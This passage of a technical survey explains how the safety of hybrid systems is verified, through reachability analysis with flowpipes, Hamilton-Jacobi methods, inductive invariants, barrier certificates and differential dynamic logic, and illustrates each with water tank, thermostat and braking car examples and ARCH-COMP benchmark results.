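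A similar theorem for safety would have to deal with loops, which pose a problem unrelated to precision. A loop can start $x$ at 0 and add 1 any number of times, so a claim about everything the loop can do is a claim about every whole number. Such claims include statements that a polynomial equation has no whole-number solution, and by Matiyasevich's theorem no program can confirm all the true ones. Requiring strict inequalities does not help, because the claim that $p(x) = 0$ has no whole-number solution can be written as "$p(x)^2 > 0$ for every whole number $x$". The argument does need $x$ to have unlimited range, which Fränzle and colleagues consider atypical of real machines. Abou El Wafa and Platzer leave safety to future work.

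Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, prove a completeness theorem for safety in a narrower setting, where a single flow follows a polynomial differential equation for a limited time from a bounded set of initial states. If such a flow is robustly safe in their sense, a program can find a proof that it is safe.

This definition of robustness allows the initial states to touch the edge of the safe set, as long as the system is strictly inside at every later moment. This matters for machines that repeat a cycle indefinitely. One can prove such a machine safe by finding a set of safe states such that every cycle that begins in the set stays in it. A cycle may then begin at the edge of that set.

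For example, suppose a cart has to stay between positions −2 and 2, and a controller resets its velocity at least every half second. The controller sets the velocity to −1 if the position is 1 or more, to 1 if it is −1 or less, and to anything from −1 to 1 otherwise. If a cycle begins at −2, the cart starts on the edge but immediately moves inwards. A definition that required a gap between the cart and the edge from the start of each cycle would reject this proof, although the cart is safe.

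The original water tank is fragile under this definition too. Its water level starts at 1 inch, on the edge, which is acceptable because the level then rises. But the level later reaches exactly 12 inches, and touching the edge at that point makes the tank fragile.

### Small errors and missing events

Robustness covers errors in a model's numbers, such as rates, delays, thresholds and sensor readings. Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues (2017), in *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, want an analysis to tolerate small changes to both the initial states and the system itself, because a model always differs from the machine it describes.

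It can even cover an event that the modeller never thought of, if the effect is small enough. Suppose the redesigned tank has a leak, not included in the model, that loses a tenth of an inch per second. The water then rises at 0.9 inches per second instead of 1 and falls at 2.1 instead of 2. The level stays between 1.8 and 10.8 inches, so the model's margin is large enough to cover the leak.

Fränzle's noisy automaton and dReach's loosened one keep the locations and transitions of the original and vary only the numbers attached to them, so neither covers a pump that fails to switch off. In the redesigned tank, a pump that does not respond to the signal at 9 inches raises the water past 12 inches after 3 seconds, and no small change to a 2-second delay produces a pump that never responds. The analysis can find this danger only if the modeller adds a location in which the pump keeps running.

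## Reachable sets when the flow is a differential equation

Few machines change at constant rates. A warm room loses heat faster than a cool one, and a car's position changes at a rate equal to its speed, which also changes. The rates in a linear hybrid automaton may not depend on the variables, so it cannot express either law. HyTech therefore cannot accept the thermostat's cooling law, $\dot{x} = -0.1x$, as it stands.

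Henzinger and colleagues warn that the word "linear" has two meanings in this field. In control theory, $\dot{x} = -0.1x$ is linear because the rate is a multiple of the variable. From here on, "linear differential equation" has this meaning, and such equations are written $\dot{x} = Ax$, where the matrix $A$ holds the weights. A formula gives the state of any single run at any time. Safety analysis, however, needs every state reached at any time from a whole set of starting states, and no comparable formula gives that set in a form that a computer can store.

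### Bounding the rates piece by piece

One remedy is to replace the differential equation with ranges of rates. While the room cools from 22 to 20 degrees, its temperature falls at between 2.0 and 2.2 degrees per hour. Replacing the flow with that range gives a linear hybrid automaton that has every run of the thermostat and some extra ones. In this automaton the cooling takes between $2/2.2 \approx 0.909$ hours and $2/2 = 1$ hour, while the true time is 0.953 hours.

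Splitting a location into smaller pieces gives tighter bounds. Suppose the modeller splits "off" into two locations, the first for temperatures from 21 to 22 and the second for 20 to 21, joined by a transition that changes no variable. The rates are then 2.1 to 2.2 in the first and 2.0 to 2.1 in the second, so the cooling takes between 0.931 and 0.976 hours. With $n$ equal pieces, the gap between the bounds is $1/(11n)$ hours, so ten pieces determine the switching time to within 33 seconds.

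As with other overapproximations, a proof that the approximation is safe also shows that the original system is safe. An alarm may be false, however, in which case the user has to use smaller pieces.

The method's weakness is the number of pieces it can require. Cutting each of six variables into ten pieces would make a million locations. Frehse (2008), in *Verification of Hybrid Systems*, uses a bouncing ball to show that not every variable always needs cutting. The ball's height changes at a rate equal to its velocity, so without a bound on the velocity every height looks reachable. The velocity changes at a constant rate, so only the velocity needs cutting. Dividing the velocities from −2 to 2 into 64 equal slices confines the height's rate to an interval of width 1/16 in each slice.

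A program can also create the pieces only where the reachable set goes, and make them smaller where the flow varies most. Frehse used this method on an electronic oscillator that keeps oscillating with a resistance of 0.20 ohms but stops with 0.24. The analysis took 72 seconds.

Small pieces also lead to inequalities with very long numbers. Frehse's remedy is to round the inequalities outwards. For example, given the region of positive $x$ and $y$ with $109x + 121y \leq 100$, the program shortens both coefficients to 6, finds that $6x + 6y$ is at most $600/109 \approx 5.5$, and rounds this up to 6. The new inequality, $6x + 6y \leq 6$, needs 3 bits per number instead of 7 and still holds throughout the region. Limiting the bits also guarantees that the computation ends, since only finitely many inequalities are possible, but the error has no bound.

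### Following the flow in short steps

The other main approach keeps the differential equation and follows it through many short time steps. This produces a flowpipe, a chain of overlapping sets that together contain every state the system passes through.

For a linear differential equation, a step of length $\delta$ multiplies the state by the matrix $e^{A\delta}$, which is the same for every state and every step. For the cooling room with $\delta = 0.1$ hours, the matrix is the single number $e^{-0.01} \approx 0.990$.

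1. **Advance the initial set.** If $X_0$ is the initial set, then $X_1 = e^{A\delta}X_0$ contains the states exactly one step later.
2. **Cover the time between.** Take the convex hull of $X_0$ and $X_1$ and enlarge it ("bloat" it) by a bound on how far a curved run can bulge away from the straight line between its endpoints.
3. **Allow for disturbances.** If unknown inputs such as wind act on the system, compute a set $V$ of all the displacements they can cause within one step, and add it. The sum of two sets, written $\oplus$, contains every point of one plus every point of the other. The result, $\Omega_0$, contains all the states of the first step.
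4. **Repeat.** Compute $\Omega_{k+1} = e^{A\delta}\Omega_k \oplus V$. Since $\Omega_k$ contains everything in one step, $\Omega_{k+1}$ contains everything in the next.
5. **Look for jumps.** Cut each $\Omega_k$ down to the location invariant and intersect it with every guard. If an intersection contains any states, apply the reset to them and start a new flowpipe in the target location.

For the room that starts at 22 degrees, $\Omega_0$ runs from 21.78 to 22 degrees. The tenth set, which covers 0.9 to 1.0 hours, runs from 19.91 to 20.11 degrees. It contains 20, so the guard holds somewhere in it, and a new flowpipe starts at 20 degrees with the heater on.

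Bloating is essential in a hybrid system. Frehse shows this with a bouncing ball whose reachable set is computed only at the sampling times. The ball is above the ground at one sample and would be below it at the next, so the guard "height is 0" never holds at a sample. The location invariant then removes the states below the ground. By the 90th sample the set is empty, and the analysis misses everything the ball does after the first bounce.

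Even in a correct construction, several consecutive sets usually touch the same guard. If each set starts its own flowpipe, the number of flowpipes multiplies with every jump. If the program merges the sets into one, it adds states that no run reaches. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of the first problem, in which a spacecraft may abort its approach to a target at any moment within a 30-minute window. The program Ariadne, which had no way of merging the resulting sets, could not finish.

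### Shapes for the sets

A program needs a shape that it can multiply by a matrix, add to another set, and intersect with a guard. No common shape supports all three operations both exactly and efficiently.

| Shape | Multiply by a matrix | Add a disturbance | Intersect with a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | approximate | exact, cheap | exact for limits on single variables |
| Polyhedron | exact | exact, very expensive | exact, cheap |
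| Zonotope | exact, cheap | exact, cheap | approximate |
| Ellipsoid | exact, cheap | approximate | approximate |
| Support function | exact, cheap | exact, cheap | expensive |

A box gives each variable a range and ignores relations between variables. Suppose the analysis of the cooling room also tracks a clock. A box around the tenth step allows any clock reading from 0.9 to 1.0 hours when the temperature reaches 20 degrees, an uncertainty of six minutes. A polyhedron can instead be a thin slanted strip from 20.11 degrees at 0.9 hours to 19.91 degrees at 1.0 hours. This keeps the relation between time and temperature and determines the switching time to within about a second.

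Polyhedra require a lot of computation when there is a disturbance, because the standard way of adding two of them uses their corners, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A cube has 8 corners, and its counterpart in 30 variables has about a billion.

A zonotope is described by a centre and a list of vectors called generators. It contains every point obtained by adding to the centre each generator times some number from −1 to 1. A step forward multiplies the centre and the generators by the matrix. To add two zonotopes, one adds their centres and joins their lists of generators. But a guard can cut a zonotope into a shape that isn't a zonotope, and the list of generators gets longer with each step.

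A support function describes a convex set $\Omega$ by how far it extends in each direction $\ell$:

$$h_\Omega(\ell) = \max_{x \in \Omega} \ell \cdot x.$$

The program finds how far $M\Omega$ extends in the direction $\ell$ by evaluating $h_\Omega$ at $M^{T}\ell$. For a sum of two sets, it adds their values in the direction $\ell$. It therefore never has to build the resulting set. A single direction is enough to check whether one temperature out of thousands stays below a limit. When the set meets a guard, the program usually picks a fixed list of directions and computes the polyhedron defined by the set's bounds in those directions, called a template polyhedron.

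These shapes are all convex and suit linear differential equations. For nonlinear ones, a program can replace the flow near the current set with a linear one, and treat the error as an additional disturbance. The error grows with the size of the set, so a large initial set may have to be split. Alternatively, it can use a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. Suppose the room starts at $21 + r$ degrees, where $r$ is unknown but lies between −1 and 1. For the first hour of cooling,

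$$x(t) = (21 + r)(1 - 0.1t + 0.005t^2) - e, \qquad 0 \leq e \leq 0.0037.$$

Because $r$ stays in the formula, the model still relates each later temperature to the one it came from. Under nonlinear flows, the reachable set can also bend, so no convex shape can match it exactly.

JuliaReach first computes a polynomial approximation of the solution, without a guaranteed error bound. It then picks a candidate error interval and substitutes the polynomial plus the interval into the integral form of the differential equation. If the result lies inside the polynomial plus the interval, the interval is a valid bound on the error. Otherwise, JuliaReach widens the interval or shortens the time step and tries again.

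### The wrapping effect

Errors from approximate shapes can compound. Suppose a system rotates its state around the origin, like an ideal pendulum plotted on suitable axes, and the initial set is an upright square. After a 45-degree rotation, the smallest upright box containing the square is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees and enclosing the result in a new upright box multiplies the width by $\sqrt{2}$ again. After eight rotations, every state is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

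Shorter steps make this worse. With one-degree steps, the width grows by a factor of $\cos 1° + \sin 1° \approx 1.0173$ per step, or about 480 over a full circle. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it occurs because the program wraps a set that already includes the excess added by earlier steps.

For linear differential equations, the cure that Frehse describes is to approximate only sets that will not be multiplied by the matrix again. Writing out the recurrence gives

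$$\Omega_{k+1} = e^{(k+1)A\delta}\,\Omega_0 \oplus e^{kA\delta}\,V \oplus \cdots \oplus e^{A\delta}\,V \oplus V.$$

The program keeps exact copies of the initial set and of $V$, and multiplies both by the matrix at every step. It puts a box around the current copy of $V$ and adds this box to a running total, which it never multiplies by the matrix. The turning example has no disturbance, so the box around the exact square is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the square. The method also takes less computation, because the work per step no longer grows with the number of steps already taken.

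This remedy requires the same matrix at every step. A jump interrupts the sequence because the program must intersect the set with the guard and start again from an approximation of the result. Nonlinear flows have no fixed matrix, which is one reason programs devote so much computation to Taylor models and to splitting the initial set.

### Refinement guided by counterexamples

A flowpipe may intersect the bad set only because it over-approximates the reachable set. Repeating the whole analysis with finer settings wastes computation on parts that were already shown to avoid the bad set. Counterexample-guided refinement, introduced above for linear hybrid automata, concentrates on the path whose flowpipe intersected it.

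Predicate abstraction groups states into blocks according to which conditions on a finite list they satisfy. The program then searches a finite graph in which an arrow from one block to another means that some state in the first can reach some state in the second.

Suppose the claim is that the heater stays off for the first 0.8 hours. Let $t$ be the time since the room was at 22 degrees, and let the questions be whether $x = 20$ and whether $t < 0.8$. The block that contains the initial state also contains the state with 20.1 degrees at 0.7 hours, from which the room reaches 20 degrees before 0.8 hours. So the graph has an arrow from the initial block to the bad one. This is a false alarm, because the room actually takes 0.953 hours to cool from 22 to 20 degrees.

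The program then adds a question that removes this path, such as whether $x \geq 22 - 2.2t$. The answer is yes at the start and stays yes because the temperature never falls faster than 2.2 degrees per hour. Any state where the answer is yes and $t < 0.8$ is above 20.24 degrees, so the arrow to the bad block disappears and the claim holds.

Systems with several automata have a different bottleneck, the huge number of combined locations. Kundu, Sarkar and Ray (2025), in *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems*, avoid building the product automaton. Their program ignores the flows at first and looks for paths through the graphs of the separate automata that lead to the bad location within a given number of jumps. It then computes a flowpipe along each path. If the flowpipe never satisfies some guard on the way, the path is impossible, so the program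 discards it, along with every longer path that begins with the same jumps, and looks for another.

Many paths differ only in the order of jumps that do not affect one another, so the program groups such paths together. In an example with three moving objects, the product automaton has 216 locations and 1,164 transitions, and 14 paths of up to five jumps lead to the bad location. The program sorts these paths into two groups, and following one group requires computing flowpipes in only 10 locations.

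The savings grow with the number of locations. With five objects, each on its own grid of nine cells, the product has 59,049 locations and 20 variables. Kundu and colleagues took 61 seconds to prove it safe for up to 10 jumps. The older program SpaceEx, which builds the reachable part of the product as it goes, exceeded their 20-minute limit with only three objects. But on an oscillator with 66 variables and 4 locations, SpaceEx took 3 seconds and the new method took 23.

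Their program answers either "safe", which holds only up to the chosen number of jumps and a maximum time in each location, or "unknown". For linear hybrid automata, a program can check exactly whether an apparent contact with the bad set is real by solving linear inequalities. With linear differential equations, the same check involves exponentials, and no algorithm solves such problems in general. Their program therefore stops and answers "unknown" as soon as the flowpipe of any path touches the bad set, even if the contact is due to the approximation.

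### Working backwards against a worst-case disturbance

Flowpipe methods compute forward from the initial states under a given controller. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead works backward from the failure states to find every state from which a disturbance can force a failure, whatever the controller does.

Consider a car at distance $s$ from a stationary obstacle, driving towards it at speed $v$. The brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, but a wet road may take away up to 2 of those 8. In the worst case the car needs $v^2/12$ metres to stop. The quantity

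$$V(s, v) = s - \frac{v^2}{12}$$

is therefore the smallest gap that the best braking can guarantee. At 24 metres per second and 40 metres away, $V$ is −8, so the road can force a collision. On a road that is certain to be dry the same car would stop in 36 metres.

In general, the analyst chooses a function $l(x)$ that is zero or negative exactly on the failure states, such as the gap $s$. The value $V(x, t)$ is the lowest $l$ that occurs between time $t$ and a deadline $T$ if the controller tries to keep $l$ high and the disturbance tries to make it low. It is the solution of

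$$\min\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x, u, d),\;\; l(x) - V \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x, T) = l(x),$$

where $f$ gives the rates of change, $u$ is the control and $d$ the disturbance. The first term is the rate at which $V$ changes along a run on which both sides play their best. That rate is zero unless the present moment is already the worst one, in which case $V = l$. For the braking car, the gap shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed falls at 6, so $\nabla V \cdot f = -v + (v/6) \cdot 6 = 0$. The disturbance may respond to what the controller is doing at each instant but cannot foresee what it will do later.

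A computer usually solves the equation on a grid, working back from the deadline. With 100 grid points for each variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, four variables need 100 million, and six need a trillion. This limits the method to systems with few variables, although it handles nonlinear flows and disturbances without special treatment.

Until recently, most methods of this kind for hybrid systems alternated between solving the equation within each location and computing the effect of the jumps, until nothing changed. Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, build on their 2024 equation, which handles flows and jumps together. Each location has its own value function. After every time step, the program compares the value of staying in a location with the value of each state the controller could jump to, and keeps the best. Where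 the location invariant fails, the system cannot stay. If the surroundings choose the jump instead of the controller, the program uses the worst value. The work grows with the square of the number of locations, which is slow compared with how it grows with the number of variables.

One of their examples is a simulated robot that must jump over obstacles taller than its half-metre legs. It can push against the ground while standing but has no control in flight. The unsafe set therefore contains states in which the robot is still well short of the obstacle but moving too fast to jump in time, and states in which it is in the air on a path that will hit the obstacle. The 2026 paper also adds a rule for overriding an unsafe controller during operation, and computes the states from which a system can reach a goal without failing on the way. The team tested the second addition on a four-legged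 robot.

Borquez and colleagues acknowledge that a grid gives only an approximate value function. Flowpipe programs round outwards, so their errors can cause false alarms but not false proofs of safety. Grid errors can make the computed unsafe set too large or too small, so a state just outside it may be unsafe.

### What current programs achieve

The most recent comparison of flowpipe programs is the July 2026 round of the ARCH-COMP competition. The organisers ran two programs, CORA and JuliaReach, on problems with linear differential equations, and six on nonlinear problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Linear Continuous Dynamics* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) reports the linear results. The table shows selected results from both categories for CORA and JuliaReach, the two programs that took part in both. All these runs cover the time between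 steps.

| Problem | Variables | Time covered | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading in a block | 125,000 | 40 units | 1,193 s | no result |
| Vibrating beam, varying load | 2,000 | 0.01 s | 68 s | 869 s |
| Car powertrain, 3 locations | 51 | 2 s | 227 s | 0.009 s |
| Spacecraft, may abort at any time up to minute 240 | 4 | 300 min | 239 s | no result |
| Two coupled oscillators, nonlinear | 4, and an unknown constant | 7 units | 571 s | 0.4 s |
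| Enzyme reactions, nonlinear | 7 | 20 units | 248 s | 0.9 s |
| Electrical grid after a fault, nonlinear | 15, and 27 algebraic equations | 5 s | 299 s | no result |

The largest problems have no jumps. The heat problem models a block of material as a grid of 50 × 50 × 50 points, and the task is to find how warm the centre gets, which involves only one direction in a 125,000-dimensional space. JuliaReach also solved it, in 3,180 seconds, but checked only the sampling times. Neither program solved the version with a million variables.

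Jumps that may happen at any time in a long window are hard to analyze even with few variables. If the spacecraft aborts at exactly minute 120, CORA needs 11 seconds and JuliaReach about 1. If it may abort at any time up to minute 240, CORA needs 239 seconds and JuliaReach gave no result. Many jumps at nearly fixed times are much easier. A model of an electric brake makes 1,001 jumps within a tenth of a second, and JuliaReach checked it in 0.17 seconds, even with a small uncertainty in the timing of each jump.

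Nonlinear problems take longer to solve when the initial state is more uncertain. In the enzyme model, CORA took 9 seconds when each starting value was known to within 0.01, and 248 seconds when it was known to within 0.1. For the coupled oscillators, CORA had to split the initial set into 13 parts.

The developers usually choose the settings by hand for each problem, so a newcomer may not match these times. To test the programs without such help, the organisers also generate random problems that the developers do not see in advance. CORA solved all six of these, including one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds. JuliaReach solved those with 10 and 50 variables, in 0.2 and 15 seconds, but none with 500 or more.

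Different programs may also prove slightly different claims. In one problem, a car follows a planned path while bounded disturbances push it. JuliaReach proved the car safe in 32 seconds, CORA in 152, and DynIbex in 573. But JuliaReach cannot represent a disturbance that varies over time, so it treated each one as an unknown constant. Its proof covers a steady sideways push of any permitted strength, but not one that changes direction.

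Two well-known programs, SpaceEx and Flow*, have no results in these reports because neither took part. Flow*, which uses Taylor models for nonlinear hybrid systems, did compete six years earlier, according to the *ARCH-COMP20 category report* (2020).

### Beyond the time horizon

Most of these results prove nothing about what happens after a fixed time. If a tank has an inch to spare and its level rises by a hundredth of an inch in each cycle, it passes any check that covers fewer than 100 cycles but overflows later.

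The spacecraft example shows how much a time horizon can leave unchecked. In the nonlinear version, the spacecraft may abort its approach between minutes 120 and 150, after which it drifts with its engines off. The check ends at minute 200, so it covers only 50 minutes of drifting after an abort at minute 150. The linear version runs for 300 minutes. A first analysis of that version suggested that aborting is safe up to about minute 250, and the organisers included an abort at minute 260 as a case they presumed unsafe.

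A finite flowpipe can sometimes settle the question for all time. If the system returns to a set of states the analysis has already explored, everything it does next is also in the flowpipe. For the strict thermostat, one 99-minute cycle is enough. The heater switches off at exactly 22 degrees, which is the initial state, so intersecting the flowpipe with this guard removes any accumulated error.

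CORA used this idea for three vehicles driving in a convoy that sometimes lose radio contact. It computed the reachable set up to 50 seconds, enlarged it by 1%, and checked that the system re-enters the enlarged set. This took 162 seconds and proved that the vehicles always keep the required distances. The problem was the only one of the five convoy problems in the linear category with an unlimited time horizon, and JuliaReach gave no result for it.

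Such a return may never show up in the computation, even for a safe system, because the approximation can grow faster than the real set shrinks. Bounding the rates lets a program keep the polyhedra simple enough for the rounds to end. Frehse analysed a chemical plant with such a model, in which the flows between tanks lie within constant bounds. The controller and plant together had 266 locations, and the program PHAVer computed the reachable states for unlimited time in 2 to 21 minutes.

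A safety proof can cover all time without following the flow. For the enzyme model, the program PRoTECT produced such a proof in 4.4 seconds by finding a boundary between the initial and bad states that no run can cross.

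## Proving safety with invariants

The boundary that PRoTECT found for the enzyme model is the edge of an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the initial states and that no flow or jump leaves. Anyone who has a candidate for such a set can prove a system safe by checking three things:

1. The set contains every initial state.
2. No flow or jump leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.
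3. The set contains no bad state.

Every reachable state is the end of a run with finitely many flows and jumps. The run starts inside the invariant set and no flow or jump takes it out, so it also ends inside. This argument holds for runs of any duration and doesn't require working out which states the system reaches.

The earlier argument about the looser thermostat was a proof of this kind, using the set of all states between 18 and 22 degrees. It relied on the location invariants, which the modeller assumes without proof.

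The original water tank shows why a candidate can be hard to find. The obvious one is the safety claim itself, a level between 1 and 12 inches in every location. Every run stays within these limits, yet the set is not an inductive invariant. It contains the state in which the monitor has just told the pump to stop and the level is already 12 inches, and two seconds later the level is 14. No run reaches that state, but the second check covers every state in the set, reachable or not. The remedy is to use a smaller set, with a separate condition for each location:

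| Location | States in the set |
|---|---|
| 0, pump on | $1 \leq y \leq 10$ |
| 1, pump still on after the signal | $0 \leq x \leq 2$ and $y = 10 + x$ |
| 2, pump off | $5 \leq y \leq 12$ |
| 3, pump still off after the signal | $0 \leq x \leq 2$ and $y = 5 - 2x$ |

Each flow preserves the condition in its own row, and each jump leads to a state that satisfies the condition in the next row. For example, the pump stops when $x = 2$, so the level is then exactly 12, which the row for location 2 allows.

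The round-by-round computation for linear hybrid automata also produces an inductive invariant if it stops, because it stops only when no flow or jump leads out of the set. In an invariant proof, however, the set can come from any source, including a guess, as long as it passes the three checks.

Every safe system has at least one inductive invariant, the set of its reachable states, but there may be no way to write one down. If every safe linear hybrid automaton had an inductive invariant made of finitely many polyhedra, a program could try all such sets in turn until one passed the checks. Running this program alongside a search for bad runs would decide reachability. But reachability is undecidable for these automata, so some safe ones have no inductive invariant of that form.

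### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car at position $x$ drives at speed $v$ towards an obstacle at position $m$, and its brakes decelerate it at $b$ metres per second squared. The bad states are those with $x > m$. While the car brakes, it follows $\dot{x} = v$ and $\dot{v} = -b$, with the location invariant $v \geq 0$ because brakes do not make a car reverse.

The set $x \leq m$ fails the second check, because it contains a car that is one metre from the obstacle and moving at 10 metres per second. A better candidate takes the speed into account. Stopping takes $v/b$ seconds and covers $v^2/2b$ metres, so the car can stop in time if

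$$v^2 \leq 2b(m - x).$$

While the car brakes, the left side of $v^2 \le 2b(m - x)$ changes at the rate $2v \cdot (-b) = -2bv$, and the right side changes at the same rate, $2b \cdot (-v) = -2bv$. The gap between the sides therefore stays constant, and the inequality remains true. The inequality also excludes every bad state, because $v^2$ is never negative and so $m - x$ can't be either. With $v = 10$ and $b = 5$, the car needs 10 metres to stop.

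A real controller does not brake all the time. Suppose that at each decision it either brakes or accelerates at $A$, and that up to $\varepsilon$ seconds may pass before its next decision. If it accelerates for the full $\varepsilon$ seconds, the car travels $v\varepsilon + A\varepsilon^2/2$ metres and reaches the speed $v + A\varepsilon$. It must still be able to stop from there, so accelerating is safe only if

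$$m - x \geq v\varepsilon + \frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b}.$$

With $A = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the car travels 5.25 metres before the next decision and reaches 11 metres per second. It then needs 12.1 metres to stop, for a total of 17.35 metres, compared with 10 metres for braking alone.

The set $v^2 \leq 2b(m-x)$ is still an inductive invariant if the controller accelerates only when the condition above holds. The controller's decision doesn't itself change the position or speed. Braking preserves the inequality, as already shown. Accelerating for less than $\varepsilon$ seconds uses less room than accelerating for the full $\varepsilon$ seconds, so the inequality holds throughout. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second, 12 metres from the obstacle, is in the set, but its controller has to brake because the condition for accelerating doesn't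 hold.

The condition depends on the limit $\varepsilon$. If the car starts to accelerate at 17.35 metres and the next decision comes after 0.6 seconds instead of 0.5, the car hits the obstacle at almost 4 metres per second.

### Barrier certificates

The car's invariant is the set where the function $B = v^2 - 2b(m-x)$ is zero or negative. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), made such functions into a general method. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state with three properties:

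- $B \leq 0$ in every initial state.
- $B > 0$ in every bad state.
- $B$ never increases along a flow, which means that $\nabla B \cdot f \leq 0$ wherever the location invariant holds, where $f$ gives the rates of the variables.

A run therefore starts with $B \leq 0$ and can never reach a bad state. Each location of a hybrid system may have its own function, provided that every jump from a state where the old location's function is at most zero leads to a state where the new location's function is also at most zero.

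The method handles disturbances easily, because the third property can be required to hold for every value they may take. For the wet road in the previous section, where the brakes deliver between 6 and 8, the function $v^2 - 12(m - x)$ works. Its rate of change is $12v - 2dv$ when the brakes deliver $d$, which is never positive if $d$ is at least 6. The function is zero exactly where the Hamilton-Jacobi value of that example is zero. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007) extends the method to random disturbances, where it gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state.

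Checking that the rate of $B$ is at most zero on the boundary, where $B = 0$, is not enough to prove safety, even though a run has to cross the boundary to escape. Prajna and Jadbabaie's first theorem requires only this of the rate, so it is wrong as stated. Doyen, Frehse and colleagues give a counterexample in their handbook chapter *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2018). Let $\dot{x} = 1$ and $B = x^2$, and suppose that the system starts at 0 and the bad states are those with $x \geq 1$. The boundary is the single point $x = 0$, where the rate of $B$ is $2x = 0$, so the theorem's conditions all hold, but the system reaches a bad state after one second. Checking only the boundary is sound if the rate there has to be strictly negative. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a correct version that checks every state.

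### Searching for the function

Checking a barrier certificate is usually much easier than finding one. The standard search fixes the form of the function and leaves some numbers in it unknown. For the braking car with $b = 5$, we can take $B = v^2 - c(m - x)$ with an unknown $c$. $B$ is positive in all bad states if $c > 0$. Its rate of change is $(c - 10)v$, so it never increases if $c \leq 10$. If the car starts 15 metres away at 10 metres per second, $B$ starts at $100 - 15c$. This must not be positive, so $c$ must be at least $6\tfrac{2}{3}$, and any $c$ from $6\tfrac{2}{3}$ to 10 proves the car safe. If the car starts 8 metres away at the same speed, $c$ would have to be at least 12.5, so no value works, because the car cannot stop in time.

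In general $B$ is a polynomial with many unknown coefficients, and the program has to choose them so that certain other polynomials are never negative. Testing this exactly is NP-hard. Programs therefore look for something stronger, a way to write each polynomial as a sum of squares, such as

$$x^2 - 2xy + 2y^2 = (x - y)^2 + y^2.$$

A sum of squares cannot be negative, and semidefinite programming, an efficient kind of optimisation, can find such sums. For polynomials of a fixed degree, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

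The search works well when the conditions are convex, meaning that any average of two solutions is also a solution, because it then can't get stuck at a local optimum. Checking the function's rate of change in every state, rather than only on the boundary, makes the conditions convex. But these conditions rule out some functions that would have proved the system safe. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) relaxes the conditions while keeping them convex, and combines two functions into one certificate when neither is enough by itself.

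Other programs use a neural network as the function. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual cycle. A program trains the network until it has the required properties at a sample of states. A verifier, often an SMT solver (a program that looks for values that satisfy a logical formula), then either proves the properties for all states or finds a state where they fail, which the program adds to the training data. The verifier limits the size of the network because SMT solvers scale poorly to deep networks, as *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes. Loosening the second check can also help. For systems that move in discrete steps, *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) uses several successive states instead of one and finds certificates where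 the ordinary conditions yield none.

The latest searches use language models. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed a formula, then SMT solvers and the proof checker Lean tested it. In one example, a system with two variables and a controller starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around $(2, 2)$. The model proposed a control law and, as the barrier, the unit circle around the origin. SMT solvers quickly confirmed that the control stays within its limits and that the circle separates the starting region from the forbidden disc.

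The remaining claim, that every flow on the circle points inwards, involves a cosine. Only one of the solvers could attempt it, and it timed out after 30 seconds. The model then wrote proofs in Lean, which rejected the first two and accepted the third. On the circle, the function $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ rises at a rate of at least 0.3, where rising means moving inwards because the signs are the reverse of those above. Since this rate is strictly positive, checking only the boundary is sound here.

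Cao and colleagues verified certificates of safety or stability for 81 of 105 problems. SMT solvers alone left 22 of those 81 certificates unresolved. Invalid proposals from a language model don't make a proof unsound, because a certificate is accepted only if every check succeeds.

### Differential dynamic logic and KeYmaera X

The formula for the car's distance holds for every speed, braking power and delay. To prove such formulas with a computer's help, one can write both the system and the claim in differential dynamic logic. It describes a system with a hybrid program instead of a graph of locations:

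| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| $x := e$ | sets $x$ to the value of $e$ |
| $x := *$ | sets $x$ to any number |
| $?Q$ | discards the run unless $Q$ holds |
| $x' = f(x) \,\&\, Q$ | follows the flow for any length of time, as long as $Q$ holds |
| $\alpha;\beta$ | runs $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | runs either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| $\alpha^*$ | repeats $\alpha$ any number of times, possibly none |

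A test such as $?Q$ does the work of a guard, and the condition after the $\&$ does the work of a location invariant. If $\mathit{far}$ stands for the condition under which accelerating is safe, the car is the program

$$\mathit{car} \equiv \big((a := -b \,\cup\, (?v = 0;\ a := 0) \,\cup\, (?\mathit{far};\ a := A));\ t := 0;\ \{x' = v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1 \,\&\, v \geq 0 \wedge t \leq \varepsilon\}\big)^*.$$

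In each round the controller brakes, keeps the car still if it has stopped, or accelerates if there is room. Then the car moves for at most $\varepsilon$ seconds.

Two operators turn programs into claims. The box $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ holds after every run of $\alpha$, and the diamond $\langle\alpha\rangle P$ means that $P$ holds after at least one. Safety is a claim with a box:

$$v^2 \leq 2b(m-x) \;\rightarrow\; [\mathit{car}]\; x \leq m,$$

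for positive $b$ and nonnegative $A$ and $\varepsilon$. Since a flow may stop at any moment, "after every run" includes every moment on the way.

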